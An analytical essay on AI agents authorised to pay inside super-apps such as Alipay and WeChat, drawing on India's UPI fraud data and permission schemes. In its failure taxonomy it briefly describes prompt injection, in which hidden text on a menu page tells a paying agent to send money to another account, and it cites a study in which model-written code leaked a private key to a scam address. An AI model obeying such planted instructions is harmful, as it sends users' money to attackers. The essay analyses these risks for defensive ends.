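# Lessons from super-apps for AI agents with authority to pay

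## Super-apps and AI agents that pay

A super-app is a mobile app that offers many services, from its own company and from others, under one login and one payment system. The two largest, Alipay and WeChat, are Chinese. Alipay began as a way to pay for online shopping and then added other services, while WeChat began as a messaging app and added payment later. A user of either can pay an electricity bill, hail a taxi, check a doctor's schedule and buy lunch without opening another app.

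A super-app's host is the company that runs it and sets the rules for the services inside it. Ant Group is the host of Alipay, and Tencent is the host of WeChat. Hosts build only a small part of what their users see. Most of the rest is mini-programs, small applications that outside firms build to run inside the super-app. Alipay has more than one million of them by the company's own count (Cheng, *Alipay wants more than a supporting role in the AI era*), and they cover everything from insurance to government paperwork. The user pays in all of them from the same wallet, an account in the app that holds money or links to a bank account or card.

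Other regions have their own super-apps. Grab, which started with taxi bookings in Malaysia, now sells rides, meals and financial services across much of Southeast Asia. Paytm, in India, grew from phone top-ups into bills, tickets and shopping. India also has the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a shared network that many competing apps, including Paytm, use to move money between bank accounts. People sometimes mention UPI alongside super-apps, but it has no shops or mini-programs, so its history is relevant to how payments work and hardly at all to how a host controls outside firms.

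Since 2025 several hosts have let AI systems into this arrangement. A paying agent is an AI system that can start or complete payments for a user. The Payment & Clearing Association of China, the industry's self-regulatory body, defines it more narrowly as an agent that deals with online shops and other digital services, then initiates and executes payment instructions with the user's authorisation and in line with the user's real intentions (Wu, 2026, *如何给AI支付立规矩？*, *People's Daily*). Much of the difficulty with paying agents arises because an agent can stay within its authorisation and still buy something the user did not want.

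### One coffee order, with and without an agent

Suppose a user orders a latte from the chain Luckin Coffee through a mini-program in Alipay. The user first looks through the menu and chooses a drink and a branch. The mini-program then sends the order and its price to the chain. Next, the payment provider (the bank or licensed firm that carries out the payment) authenticates the user, checking by password, fingerprint or face that the person holding the phone is the account holder. Authorisation is a separate step, though a single touch on the screen often covers both. Here the user agrees to pay this amount to this seller, and the provider checks the balance, applies its fraud rules and accepts the instruction.

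During settlement, the chain receives the money, which passes through the user's bank if the wallet draws on a linked account. The chain is responsible for delivery, so its staff make the coffee, and the user or a courier collects it. If the drink is wrong or never arrives, the user asks the chain for a refund and appeals to the host if the chain refuses, and the provider sends back any money refunded.

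Customers used to reach the payment app late in this sequence. Cheng describes a customer who opens a food delivery platform, orders milk tea and uses Alipay only at checkout. With Abao, the agent that Alipay introduced in 2026, the customer types a request into a chat box, and the selection, coupon, order and payment are all handled in that conversation. The same latte order then goes as follows.

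| Step | Who acts when an agent orders | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | The agent, working from a request such as "a latte nearby for under 20 yuan" | The user may never see the alternatives |
| Order | The agent fills in drink, branch and coupon | A misread request turns into a valid order |
| Authentication | The provider checks the user and also has to identify the agent | There are two identities to check |
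| Authorisation | The user confirms the order, or the provider compares it with limits the user set earlier | Consent may come before the order exists |
| Settlement | The provider and the banks | Nothing |
| Delivery | The chain and the courier | The user may learn only now what the agent bought |
| Refund | The user, or the agent for the user, applies to the chain | The chain may have delivered exactly what the agent ordered |

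A seller's refund policy depends mostly on whether the goods arrived as ordered, and a payment provider's on whether the user approved the payment. Neither may cover a user who wanted a hot latte when a genuine agent, acting within its limits, correctly placed an order for an iced one. The seller delivered what was ordered, and the user did in a sense approve the payment. The mistake happened at the first step, but the user discovers it at the sixth, after the money has gone.

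### How much the agent decides

Whether anyone catches that mistake in time depends mainly on the authorisation row, and the Chinese industry has a scale for it. Yicai Global's *China's Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments* gives three stages:

1. Agent-assisted payment. The agent searches and prepares the order, and a person approves the payment.
2. Autonomous payment under preset conditions. The user fixes the conditions beforehand and the agent pays whenever an order satisfies them: the same latte every weekday at eight, say, as long as it costs less than 20 yuan.
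3. Autonomous payment under general conditions. The user states a broad aim ("keep the office in coffee this week") and the agent works out what to buy, where and when.

The association's members must notify it before they offer the public agents at the second or third stage, the two autonomous ones, according to Du (2026), in *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地*. UnionPay, the Chinese bank-card network, uses almost the same scale. It gives a phone top-up as an example of the middle stage and expects the last stage, in which agents interpret vague requests, to need new risk controls and refund procedures, according to Caixin's *When AI Spends, Card Networks Scramble to Keep Payments Safe* (2026).

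The gap between the second stage and the third is arguably bigger. A computer can check an order against a price limit, a named seller and a time of day, and it will get the same result every time. It can't check an order against "keep the office in coffee" in the same way, because the phrase has to be interpreted. At the third stage, the agent interprets it, even though the phrase is supposed to limit that agent's purchases.

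Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, treat the same problem as one of system design. Language models produce text by sampling from probabilities, so the same request can lead to different results. Payment systems, by contrast, use fixed rules to approve or reject each payment, which is legally final once the money has moved. Davidovic and Tourpe see the danger as letting a language model make irreversible payments without a check in between, so they divide the work into three layers.

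The top layer, intent and orchestration, belongs to the agent. The agent turns "a latte nearby for under 20 yuan" into a structured proposal with a seller, an item and a price, but it cannot approve or execute anything. The middle layer, control and authorisation, applies fixed rules to the proposal. It compares the proposal with the user's mandate (the user's limits on the amount, time, seller and purpose of the agent's purchases) and runs the provider's usual fraud and money-laundering checks. A proposal that fails is either returned to the agent for revision or rejected. The bottom layer, settlement, executes what the middle layer has approved and may not alter or reinterpret it.

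Reducing a model's randomness would not remove the need for this division. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that even a more predictable model does not guarantee that the same input will produce the same decision, or that a lawyer could reconstruct why it made a particular payment. They present the layers as a design principle and do not claim that every existing system follows them.

It seems sound as a design principle, though it protects the user from less than the diagram might suggest. The middle layer would stop a 400-yuan coffee machine but allow the iced latte, which breaks no rule. Davidovic and Tourpe also raise a legal difficulty here: most payment law requires that a provider be able to trace each payment to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent, and a purchase under a mandate may have only a general permission rather than its own instruction.

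### How far deployment has gone

Alipay launched AI Pay, its service for payments through agents, in 2025. The service processed more than 120 million transactions in one week of February 2026, according to FF News' *Alipay AI Payment Exceeds 120 Million Transactions in One Week* (2026). On 26 May the company put the total since launch at 300 million, TechNode Global reported. That one week therefore accounted for about 40 per cent of the total. Even if all the other payments came after it, the average over the following fifteen weeks was about 12 million a week, a tenth of the February figure.

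A giveaway very probably explains the peak. In January Alibaba, Ant's affiliate, had connected its chatbot app Qwen to AI Pay so that users could order food and drinks by chatting. On 6 February the app began a 3 billion yuan ($430 million) promotion for the Chinese New Year. The first phase offered a 25-yuan voucher for a free drink and drew so many new users that the service failed, according to Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). KrASIA's *Alibaba's latest Qwen subsidies are a bet on agentic commerce* puts the first day's drink orders at ten million. By 11 February the app had taken over 120 million orders, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen App's CNY Campaign Attracts Over 120 Million Orders*.

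Judging by the matching numbers and dates, the Qwen orders and the AI Pay transactions are probably largely the same events, and it is hard to think of another explanation. The budget also supports this, since three billion yuan would fund 120 million vouchers of 25 yuan each. That match may be partly coincidence, because the campaign had further phases and other coupons, but the size of the peak may reflect how much Alibaba chose to spend. China Daily's *AI-supported services score big in holiday season* (2026) gives "exceeding 120 million" as AI Pay's figure for the whole of February. Either the other three weeks added very little, or the newspaper reported the weekly figure as a monthly one.

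Alibaba says about 1.56 million people aged 60 and over made their first online purchase through Qwen in those six days of the promotion, and nearly half of all orders came from counties and rural areas. For errors and fraud, these first-time buyers matter more than the headline number, because they have little experience of what a normal order or payment request looks like.

Figures from later in the year show no second surge. Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, gave the total as "over 300 million" at the end of June, and in mid-September Caijing's *支付宝 AI 支付获全球支付创新大奖* (2026) still put it at 300 million. A round number that is unchanged for almost four months could reflect slow growth or a company repeating an old milestone, so it is weak evidence about growth. In August, Han predicted "explosive growth" within six to twelve months, as Yicai Global's *Ant CEO Predicts 'Explosive Growth' in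 Agentic Commerce* reports. Guo Tao, an investor cited in the same article, warned that merchants would lose interest quickly if they saw no tangible benefit.

The number of places where an agent can pay has grown. Abao entered invitation-only testing on 16 June (Wu, 2026, *Alipay introduces AI-powered Abao*), and by mid-August it connected to more than 10,000 services. In September Alipay announced another agent, this one to manage AI payments, with functions including recurring purchases and assisted buying (TechNode, 2026, *Alipay to launch an AI wallet agent for trusted AI payments*). Ant merged three divisions that month to speed up its work on agent commerce. The merged unit's president, Wu Minzhi, said in late November that every product was "worth rebuilding" around agents (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *New Alipay President Says AI Is Shifting From Chatbots to Action*).

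Tencent has moved more cautiously. Caixin's *Tencent Lets AI Agent Make Purchases Through WeChat Pay* (2026) reports that on 17 June the company connected its agent, WorkBuddy, to WeChat Pay, at first for local services such as group-buying deals on the platform Meituan. The agent spends from an "AI card", a separate balance that the user tops up, and the user confirms each purchase with a password. UnionPay and 15 banks announced bank cards for agents in July. Davidovic and Tourpe point to India's Hello UPI, which lets people start a UPI payment by voice but still executes the payment by fixed rules.

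Agents probably decided on few of these payments themselves. Wu (2026), in *当AI帮人决策"买单"，如何筑牢支付安全底线*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, says that agent payment worldwide is still at the assisted stage, with a person giving the final approval. The 300 million payments therefore show that people will let an agent prepare a cheap purchase, especially a free one, but they are weak evidence about what happens when nobody checks the order. Products for unchecked orders already exist. Alipay+'s *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce*, which advertises Ant's payment protocol to other wallet companies, promises background payments without "manual confirmation for every small transaction".

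### Why super-apps are a useful comparison

There is little experience of autonomous payment so far, so the older record of super-apps is useful. In China, at least, that record applies directly to agents. Abao and WorkBuddy use the same wallets and many of the same outside services that people have used manually for years, so they are exposed to any weakness in those wallets.

Four features of super-apps carry over to AI agents that can pay. The first is stored credentials. A user links a bank account once and can then spend from it after only a light check, which is convenient but also makes it easier for anyone who gets into the user's account to spend the money. An agent needs the same lasting access, or it would have to stop at every checkout. The second is the single login, which lets whoever controls it use a taxi service, a shop and a savings product. An agent with access to all of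 them has the same reach.

Hosts also depend on outside services. Alipay has had to decide which firms may offer mini-programs, and it now has to decide which may connect to Abao through routes such as the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for linking AI models to other software). Lastly, settlement is fast, so money can reach a seller or a thief before the user notices anything. The user then depends on someone else's willingness to return it. An agent that works in the background lengthens the time before the user notices.

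One large limit of the comparison is that a person made each choice in the older apps. Even a user who chose badly or was influenced by a fraudster had seen the seller and the price, and could later say what they had meant to buy. Lu Lei, a deputy governor of China's central bank, told an industry forum in August that existing rules and dispute procedures all assume that a human makes the final decision, and do not fit payments that agents initiate. Caixin's account of the card networks calls this the "real human assumption" and reports that both risk controls and liability rules depend on it. For instance, a fraud system that looks for unusual behaviour uses human behaviour as its baseline.

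The super-apps' experience should transfer best to protecting logins, screening outside firms and recovering money that has already moved, because human choice played little part in these. It transfers less well to establishing whether the user agreed to a payment. It is still somewhat relevant there, because the apps have long let users approve a subscription or a run of taxi fares once and pay without further confirmation. But in those cases the user had picked the service and often taken the ride, whereas a coffee-buying agent at the third stage would pick the shop and the drink as well.

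## Five kinds of payment failure

Disputes over mobile payments used to be mostly about whether the account holder had approved the payment. An unauthorised payment is one that neither the account holder nor anyone acting with their authority approved, such as one made by a thief. A deceived payment is one the account holder approved because a fraudster tricked them. Regulators call this authorised push payment fraud.

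A user can authorise an agent's purchase in general terms without approving the payment that follows, which allows three more kinds of failure. In an out-of-mandate payment, a genuine agent exceeds or misreads what the user authorised. In a misled-agent payment, a third party gives the agent false information or instructions and the agent pays as a result. In a regretted payment, the agent keeps to its mandate but the user wishes it had not paid.

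An order for coffee could go wrong in all five ways:

| Kind | Example | Who made the error | What the payment provider can see | Which record would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | A thief gets into the wallet and buys gift cards | Nobody approved it by mistake, though weak security may have helped the thief | Correct credentials, perhaps on an unfamiliar phone | The log of logins, devices and authentication |
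| Deceived | A caller posing as the café asks for a "deposit" and the user sends it | The user, because a fraudster lied | The usual user, on the usual phone, with the right password | The calls and messages, and the history of the receiving account |
| Out-of-mandate | The user asks for a hot latte and the agent orders an iced one, or a 400-yuan coffee machine | The agent, and the company that built or runs it | A genuine agent, and a breach only if the order breaks a limit the provider holds | The user's request and limits, next to the agent's order |
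| Misled-agent | Hidden text on the menu page tells the agent to pay another account | The agent, because a third party planted the text | A genuine agent with genuine permission | A copy of what the agent read before it paid |
| Regretted | The agent buys the latte, but the user has given up coffee | The user, if anyone | An order that matches the permission | The request and limits, which match the order |

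In most of these cases the payment looks normal to the provider, which may not know whether a person or an agent made it. In *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Faulkner writes that the banks his company works with "cannot reliably distinguish" a customer from an agent acting for that customer. Faulkner runs Darwinium, which sells fraud-detection software, so he has an interest in banks worrying about this. But the claim is plausible, because fraud systems use human behavior as their baseline.

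When a customer is deceived into making a payment, the log would show only a customer sending money. Early in 2026, fraudsters in Hong Kong phoned people and posed as AlipayHK, the local version of Alipay, or its insurance partner YAS. They claimed that the victim had accidentally switched on a free trial of insurance in the app and would soon have to pay for it, then used the fear of that charge to get the victim to authorise a payment. One man transferred HK$150,000, according to FMLIT's *“AlipayHK YAS” Unauthorised Deduction Scams!* (2026), a notice from a Hong Kong anti-fraud taskforce.

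### Where the kinds meet

Whether a payment is out of mandate or regretted depends on what the user said. If the user asked only for "a latte", the agent was free to choose, and the user can complain only about the choice. If the user asked for a hot latte, an iced one is out of mandate, even though it breaks no numerical limit.

Some misreadings could be much more expensive. For *微信、支付宝纷纷布局！“动动嘴就能买单”，方便了但钱包还安全吗？*, 崔 (2026) interviewed Ouyang Rihui of the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing, who gives the example of an agent that takes "transfer 200" to mean two million. An agent might also fill the gaps in an incomplete request and buy a financial product that the user did not want. Ouyang treats these mistakes separately from attacks, in which someone uses malicious text or a cloned voice to set off a payment. That seems right, because better comprehension would prevent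 the mistakes, but an attacker may rely on the agent understanding the planted text perfectly.

A misled agent can stay within its limits. For example, a fake café could take an 18-yuan order from an agent with a 20-yuan limit and never make the coffee. The agent is still acting for the user, but on bad information, because the attacker has only changed what it reads. If an attacker instead steals the agent's access and sends payments directly, those payments are unauthorised, since the agent is no longer acting for the user.

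Alipay is building some of the records needed to tell these cases apart. *支付宝推出三大“AI收”能力，机器狗也能自己买单* (Li, 2026) describes APASS, Ant Group's system for checking an agent's identity, intent and limits when it starts a payment. APASS allows payments that pass these checks, asks the user about doubtful ones, refuses clear breaches and keeps traceable evidence. Alipay's planned wallet agent would also link the user's original request and budget to the shopping agent's actions and final purchase.

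Together, these records should be enough to distinguish an out-of-mandate payment from a regretted one. To recognise a misled agent, an investigator would also need a copy of the pages and messages the agent read, because whoever planted a false page can take it down afterwards.

The need for such records is growing. In June, users of Tencent's and Alipay's agents still confirmed every payment, as 崔 reported. The functions that Alipay announced in September let an agent make recurring purchases, or buy when a price falls below a target or a product comes back into stock. A user who sets a target price may well not want the product three months later, in which case the agent would be right about the price and still buy something unwanted.

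### What the fraud statistics show

Official statistics mostly cover theft and deception. India's are useful because the government publishes both the number of frauds on the UPI network and the number of payments. The Ministry of Finance's *Rise in Cybercrimes and Fraud linked to UPI* (2025) gives the fraud figures below, and Outlook Money's *UPI Transaction Value Reaches Rs 314 Lakh Crore In FY26* (2026) gives the payment totals. The rates are the fraud figures divided by the payment totals. India's financial year runs from April to March.

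| Financial year | Reported UPI frauds | Amount involved | UPI payments | Frauds per million payments | Fraud per ₹100,000 paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 407,000 | ₹2.42 billion | 46.0 billion | 8.9 | ₹2.9 |
| 2022–23 | 725,000 | ₹5.73 billion | 83.7 billion | 8.7 | ₹4.1 |
| 2023–24 | 1,342,000 | ₹10.87 billion | 131.1 billion | 10.2 | ₹5.4 |
| 2024–25 | 1,264,000 | ₹9.81 billion | 185.9 billion | 6.8 | ₹3.8 |
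| April–November 2025 | 1,064,000 | ₹8.05 billion | about 160 billion (estimate) | about 7 | about ₹4 |

The last row uses an estimate of about 160 billion payments, two thirds of the full-year total, because the fraud figures cover only the eight months to November. Using the full-year total would give a rate of 4.4 per million and falsely suggest a large improvement.

Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the number of reported UPI frauds tripled, but the rate per payment fell by about a quarter. The share of money involved in fraud rose over the same period, because the average fraud got larger while the average payment got smaller. Someone could use these figures to argue that UPI had become either safer or less safe. The risk in any single payment was still low, at about one reported fraud in 147,000 payments in 2024–25.

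The Reserve Bank of India's *Payment System Indicators* (2026) reports monthly on all domestic payments, including cards and large bank transfers. It recorded 343,000 frauds worth ₹4.58 billion in July 2026, or about one in every 81,000 payments. June's count of 353,000 was the highest since the series began in September 2022, although the fraud rate was higher in February 2023, at one in 47,000. The series is not a reliable measure of fraud on UPI, which accounts for 87 per cent of these payments by number but only 9 per cent by value. The large transfers make the share of money involved in fraud look much smaller than it is on UPI.

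The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) describes account takeover as "now negligible" and says that most frauds are payments that victims are deceived into making. It gives no percentages, and it credits security measures that banks took under the central bank's own guidance, so this is a regulator's judgement rather than a measurement. The judgement is believable because India requires two separate proofs of identity for digital payments, which stops a thief who has only a password but not a victim who willingly enters the PIN.

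Losses are also concentrated in large payments. In complaints to India's national cybercrime portal, payments above ₹10,000 make up about 45 per cent of cases and 98.5 per cent of the money. Even an exact count of thefts and deceptions could therefore be a poor guide to how much money people lose to each kind.

Some cases are hard to classify as either. Suppose a fraudster persuades a user to read out a one-time code and then makes the payment. The fraudster deceived the user, but the payment was unauthorised because the user never approved it. The Chinese insurer 众安保险's *网络支付账户资金损失保险条款* (2026), the terms of a policy for Alipay, WeChat Pay and online bank accounts, distinguishes cases by what the user did. It covers losses after criminals steal a password or security device, but excludes money that the user transferred and passwords that the user gave away. If fraud in China resembles fraud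 in India, a policy like this would not cover most victims.

### Why the figures disagree

Another set of official Indian figures shows a steep fall in digital payment fraud because the rules for counting it changed. *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026), from India's Ministry of Finance, records 293,239 cases reported by banks and financial institutions in 2023–24 and only 5,997 in 2025–26. According to a note under the table, since the central bank revised its rules in July 2024, banks have included only payment cases that they conclude were frauds on the bank itself. This generally excludes cases in which a fraudster deceives a customer. For 2024–25, this series contains 141 UPI frauds, while the ministry's other series contains 1.26 million.

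Totals for all bank fraud are also a poor guide to UPI fraud. They consist mostly of loan fraud, which came to ₹407 billion in 2025–26, according to the Indian Ministry of Finance's *Recovery and Refund of Defrauded Amounts* (2026).

The police portal, where victims complain, and the central bank's registry also disagree, though less obviously. Regulated firms have had to report payment frauds to the registry since it opened in 2020, according to Business Standard. Both have about 2.8 million cases for 2025, but the portal puts the money involved at ₹229 billion, while the registry's monthly figures add up to only ₹43 billion. Cases also rose from 2024 to 2025 on the portal but fell in the registry. The similar counts are probably a coincidence. Victims may report large deceptions that their banks do not classify as payment fraud, though neither source shows whether this explains the gap.

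These amounts are not users' final losses and could overstate them, because the "amount involved" in a fraud may include money that a bank later froze or returned. The central bank told the finance ministry that it keeps no data on amounts frozen, recovered or refunded. The figures could also understate how often fraud happens, because no series includes victims who never notice a small payment or are too embarrassed to report a large one. The central bank's monthly series leaves out attempted frauds and remains provisional.

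The FBI counted 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). These figures can't be turned into a fraud rate because there is no total of payments or attempts to divide them by. They also concern criminals who used AI to produce fake profiles, voices and documents, so they don't show how often a paying agent makes a mistake.

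### The 1,618-yuan insurance payment

The evidence on errors that start with an AI system still consists of single cases. *AI开始“摸钱包”了* (Jia, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper IT Times, describes one of the clearest but names neither the user nor the platform.

In April 2026 a user asked an AI assistant about buying insurance. The assistant recommended a policy and produced an Alipay payment code, a square barcode that tells the app whom to pay. The user scanned it without checking and paid 1,618 yuan. When no policy arrived, the user asked again, and the assistant replied that the delay was normal and the order would be ready by midnight. The policy still had not arrived the next day.

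An investigation found that the assistant had taken a private individual's payment code from a public web page and mistaken it for the insurer's. The platform blamed "hallucination", the usual word for a language model stating something false as fact.

The payment fits none of the five kinds exactly. The user approved it, so it was not unauthorised. It resembles a deceived payment, including the reassuring reply when the victim became suspicious, but Jia's account contains no evidence that the code's owner did anything except receive money. It was not a regretted payment either, since the user never got the insurance.

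This case is closest to an out-of-mandate payment, because the user wanted to pay an insurer and the assistant prepared a payment to someone else. But the user made the payment, so it is perhaps best described as an out-of-mandate error that the user's approval failed to catch. Payments like this are likely to be common while agents prepare payments and people give the final approval.

Sixth Tone's *AI Hallucinates Flight Refund, Sparking Memes in China* describes a similar case from May, in which a user reportedly cancelled a flight after the AI assistant Doubao wrongly said that cancelling would cost very little. Here too, the assistant gave false information and the user took the final step.

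Small changes to the facts of the insurance case would change its classification. Suppose first that the agent pays by itself. ClawTip, which the Chinese retailer JD's technology company launched in March, already allows this by letting an AI system compare prices, decide and pay within a preset limit. If such an agent sent 1,618 yuan to the stranger, the payment would clearly be out of mandate, even if the limit were 2,000 yuan, because the user had authorised a purchase from an insurer. It would also be easier to prevent, because a provider that knew the payment was for insurance could refuse to send it to a private individual's account. In the real case, the provider saw only one person paying another.

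Suppose instead that a criminal had planted the code on the web page for AI systems to find, and the user still scanned it. This would be a deceived payment, because the user would have approved it as a result of fraud. The criminal would also have deceived the assistant, but the user made the payment. Swapping payment codes is an old trick, and 众安保险's *个人微信支付账户资金被盗损失保险条款* (2026), the same insurer's policy for WeChat Pay, covers it. However, the policy covers the intended recipient, such as a shopkeeper whose code a criminal has replaced, and the user in this example was the payer.

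If the criminal planted the code and the agent paid by itself, this would be a misled-agent payment. The user would have seen neither the code nor the criminal. AI output sometimes contains scam addresses. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) shows a conversation in which a user asked for a program to buy a cryptocurrency token, and the model wrote one that would send the user's private key, the secret that controls the funds, to a scam address. Anyone who filled in the key and ran the program would have handed over the account.

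In all these versions, the payment could look the same, with 1,618 yuan going from the same wallet to the same stranger. To tell the versions apart, an investigator would need to know who gave the final approval, where the agent found the code and why it was there.

### Whether the user is simply to blame

Out-of-mandate and misled-agent payments can look like user error, because the user chose the agent, gave it access to the wallet and could have supervised it more closely. According to Jia, the terms of Alipay's AI Wallet likewise treat whatever the AI helps to complete as the user's own direct operation, at the user's risk. Tao Qian, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told China's Legal Daily that an AI system cannot bear legal responsibility and that the user must answer for the consequences of a decision (法治日报, *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导*, 2026).

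The argument is somewhat persuasive in the insurance case, since the user had a chance to check who would receive the money. It is much less so when the agent pays by itself and the user can't check anything until afterwards. It is also weak in Ouyang's example, where the user correctly says "transfer 200" and the agent mistakenly sends two million.

Tao also says that the platform behind the AI should be liable if it neglected its legal duties or failed to take proper care. Tao's colleague Zhang Linghan adds that a platform cannot excuse itself just by citing hallucination if it was careless or encouraged users to trust it unreasonably.

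A dinner reservation from the same article illustrates the problem. On 18 May a customer in Zhenjiang asked an AI app to book a restaurant, and the app confirmed the time and number of guests and said the table was reserved. The restaurant had no booking and did not accept bookings through the app, which had no way to contact restaurants. The customer could have phoned to check, but that would have avoided the error at most once and left little point in using the app. The company was able to correct the error for everyone. When a Legal Daily reporter later tried the same request, the app answered that it could not make bookings directly.

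People who work in fraud prevention do not generally hold the user primarily responsible either. Faulkner reports that in Darwinium's survey of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders, 39 per cent held the AI provider responsible when an agent's transaction goes wrong, and 20 per cent held the customer responsible. Others chose merchants or banks. These are opinions and do not establish who ought to pay.

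The five kinds make real user error easier to identify. Suppose a user means to set a limit of 200 yuan but types 2,000, and the agent spends 1,900. The agent kept to its mandate, so this is a regretted payment and the mistake was the user's. If the user had typed 200 and the agent had spent 1,900, the payment would have been out of mandate and the user would have done nothing wrong.

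## Permission given in advance

A standing permission lets a user authorize later payments once, without approving each one. A spending limit of 200 yuan is one term of such a permission. Standing permissions are older than AI agents that can make payments. Chinese apps have long used them to charge for rides and subscriptions, and India's UPI network has several kinds, some of which companies are now adapting for agents.

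These permissions differ in how much they allow, for how long, with which sellers and for what purpose. They also differ in whether the user approves anything later and in how the user can end them. Most are strict about one or two of these terms and loose about the rest.

### Password-free payment and automatic renewal

With password-free payment, a shop or app that the user has linked to a wallet can charge the wallet without a password, as long as each payment is below a certain amount. Automatic renewal is a similar permission that lets a seller charge the user again when a subscription runs out.

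Gong (2025), in *“免密”不等于“无险”*, describes a case from Beijing in which a customer named Chen wanted a cheap membership for a video service and opened a payment link from the seller. The link led to Alipay's page for switching on password-free payment, and the seller said a coupon would follow. No coupon came, and ten payments took almost 10,000 yuan from the account in about three minutes. The payments averaged just under 1,000 yuan, so a cap on each payment gives little protection if nothing limits the number of payments. The case is hard to classify because Chen approved the permission because of a lie but did not approve any of the ten payments.

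Gong also describes a truck driver named Xue who rented a vehicle. An employee of the rental firm switched on password-free payment on Xue's phone. When Xue returned the vehicle, he tried to cancel the permission, but this failed and the employee told him to ignore it. More charges followed, and by then he could not reach the employee or find the firm in the company register.

CCTV's *广告诱导开通、取消困难重重* (2026), an investigation by China's state broadcaster, found 16,122 complaints about password-free payment in 2025 on Heimao, a consumer complaints website. People complained that they had switched the feature on without knowing it, that sellers had charged them for things they didn't want, or that thieves had used it. One person's father clicked on an advertisement for short dramas at one fen (a hundredth of a yuan), ended up with a year's membership and lost more than 3,000 yuan.

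These complaints are unverified and can't be used to estimate how common the problems are, but they are useful as descriptions. Many concern the moment the user gave permission, often during a promotion or as part of a bundled offer.

The first response came in March 2025, when the China Consumers Association advised people to leave password-free payment off unless they needed it and to remove permissions from apps they rarely used, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Tips from China Consumers Association* (2025). This advice is sensible but leaves all the work to the user, and later measures put more of it on companies. Article 20 of China's platform pricing rules requires companies that offer password-free payment to display the option prominently and make it convenient to cancel. Allen & Gledhill's *China's new internet platform pricing rules* (2026) says the rules took effect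 on 10 April 2026 and run for five years. The Payment & Clearing Association has also urged the industry to end default enrolment, offer one-tap cancellation and check again when a user's spending looks unusual. For automatic renewal, Shenzhen's market regulator has issued *网络交易平台自动续费服务合规指引*, guidance that rules out pre-ticked boxes, forced bundles, hidden charges and obstacles to cancelling.

China had tried something similar with its 2021 rules on automatic renewal. In a 2022 discussion on People's Daily Online, a speaker from a consumers' association said that complaints had fallen after many companies changed their practices, but that some apps were still getting around the rules. The speaker blamed light penalties and the cost of pursuing a small claim, which led many people to give up. Rules and publicity therefore probably helped. But very similar complaints were still common in 2025,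 which suggests that a ban achieves little unless breaking it is expensive.

### Recurring, delegated and reserved payments on UPI

India's permissions have more precise limits. Under the simplest, UPI AutoPay, a user approves a recurring payment once and the merchant then collects each instalment. In 2024–25 the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, extended AutoPay to automatic top-ups of road-toll tags and travel cards. The timing of these top-ups depends on how quickly the user spends the balance, so the user may not know when the next payment will happen.

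UPI Circle, which NPCI introduced in 2024, lets an account holder share access with someone else, such as a relative. Under full delegation, the other person can complete payments alone within set limits. Under partial delegation, the other person starts a payment and the account holder completes it with a PIN. For an agent, full delegation roughly corresponds to autonomous payment and partial delegation to assisted payment.

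In October 2025 NPCI opened Circle to connected devices and software, which the law firm Khaitan & Co describes as a foundation for payments by AI agents. The user must approve each link with two proofs of identity while the two devices are close together, and the bank must check the identity of both device and user before each payment. A linked device or piece of software can pay only merchants in India, and may spend at most ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 per month. Its total limit for the first 24 hours is ₹5,000, which gives the user a day to notice a link that someone else created. A user may link up to five devices, so the limits on one account could add up to ₹75,000 a month.

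With UPI Reserve Pay, by contrast, the user blocks, or sets aside, an amount for one merchant, who can then charge it several times, according to NPCI's *Brand Guideline*. The payment company Razorpay gives the limits as ₹10,000 per block and 90 days. According to PayU's guide, *UPI Reserve Pay*, the user does not enter a PIN for each payment. In the guide's example, a shopper blocks ₹10,000 for a sale, spends ₹9,200 and gets the remaining ₹800 back.

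Reserve Pay suits an agent well because the user can choose a shop and a budget without choosing each item, though it was not designed for one. When India's central bank announced the idea, its governor, Shaktikanta Das, said it would make paying for securities and online shopping easier, according to Entrepreneur. A 2025 pilot by NPCI, Razorpay and OpenAI combined Reserve Pay with Circle so that users could shop inside ChatGPT, with the online grocer Bigbasket as an early merchant (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UPI Meets ChatGPT in India's Agentic Payments Pilot*).

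### The end of collect requests

The obvious alternative to standing permission is for the user to approve every payment, but India has a discouraging example of that too. A collect request let one UPI user ask another for money, and the second user approved the payment with a PIN. It was a handy way to remind a friend about a debt. However, fraudsters often used such requests to trick people into approving payments they had never intended to make, as Business Today's *NPCI to tighten UPI rules* (2025) explains. Every victim gave fresh approval, so the PIN did not help. (How carefully people read what they confirm is a separate question.)

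NPCI first capped each request between individuals at ₹2,000. Eastern Mirror's *NPCI bans P2P collect requests in UPI from October 1* reports that this type of fraud then fell "dramatically", but gives no figures. NPCI later told banks and payment apps to stop processing all such requests from 1 October 2025 (The Week's *NPCI to stop UPI P2P 'collect requests' from Oct 1* (2025)).

There seems to be no published measure of what the ban achieved. The overall rate of reported UPI fraud did not visibly improve from April to November 2025, but only two of those eight months came after the ban, and the figures do not separate collect-request fraud from other fraud. The ban should have ended one particular trick, which needs the banned feature, but fraudsters could have switched to other methods, and the effect on total losses is not yet known.

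NPCI's choice is still informative. One of its payment methods required users to approve every payment, but NPCI decided that restricting who could receive the money was safer than relying on that approval. A week after the ban took effect, it limited devices and software to paying merchants.

### Permissions for agents

The agent products range from those that require approval for every payment to those that require no further approval. WeChat's AI card is the strictest, with a separate balance and a password for every purchase. A mistaken payment would go through only if the user approved it, and the loss could not exceed the card's balance. Cheng explains that the user can also move money in or out at any time.

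JD's ClawTip relies only on its preset limit. Jia describes this as a "sandbox", a closed space in which the agent may act freely, but doesn't say how high the limit is. The figure matters because a limit of 5,000 yuan gives the agent much broader permission than one of 50 yuan.

Alipay announced its AI Wallet in May 2026. Users can manage money in the wallet, authorise agents and control what those agents do. Alipay says its system limits authorised spending.

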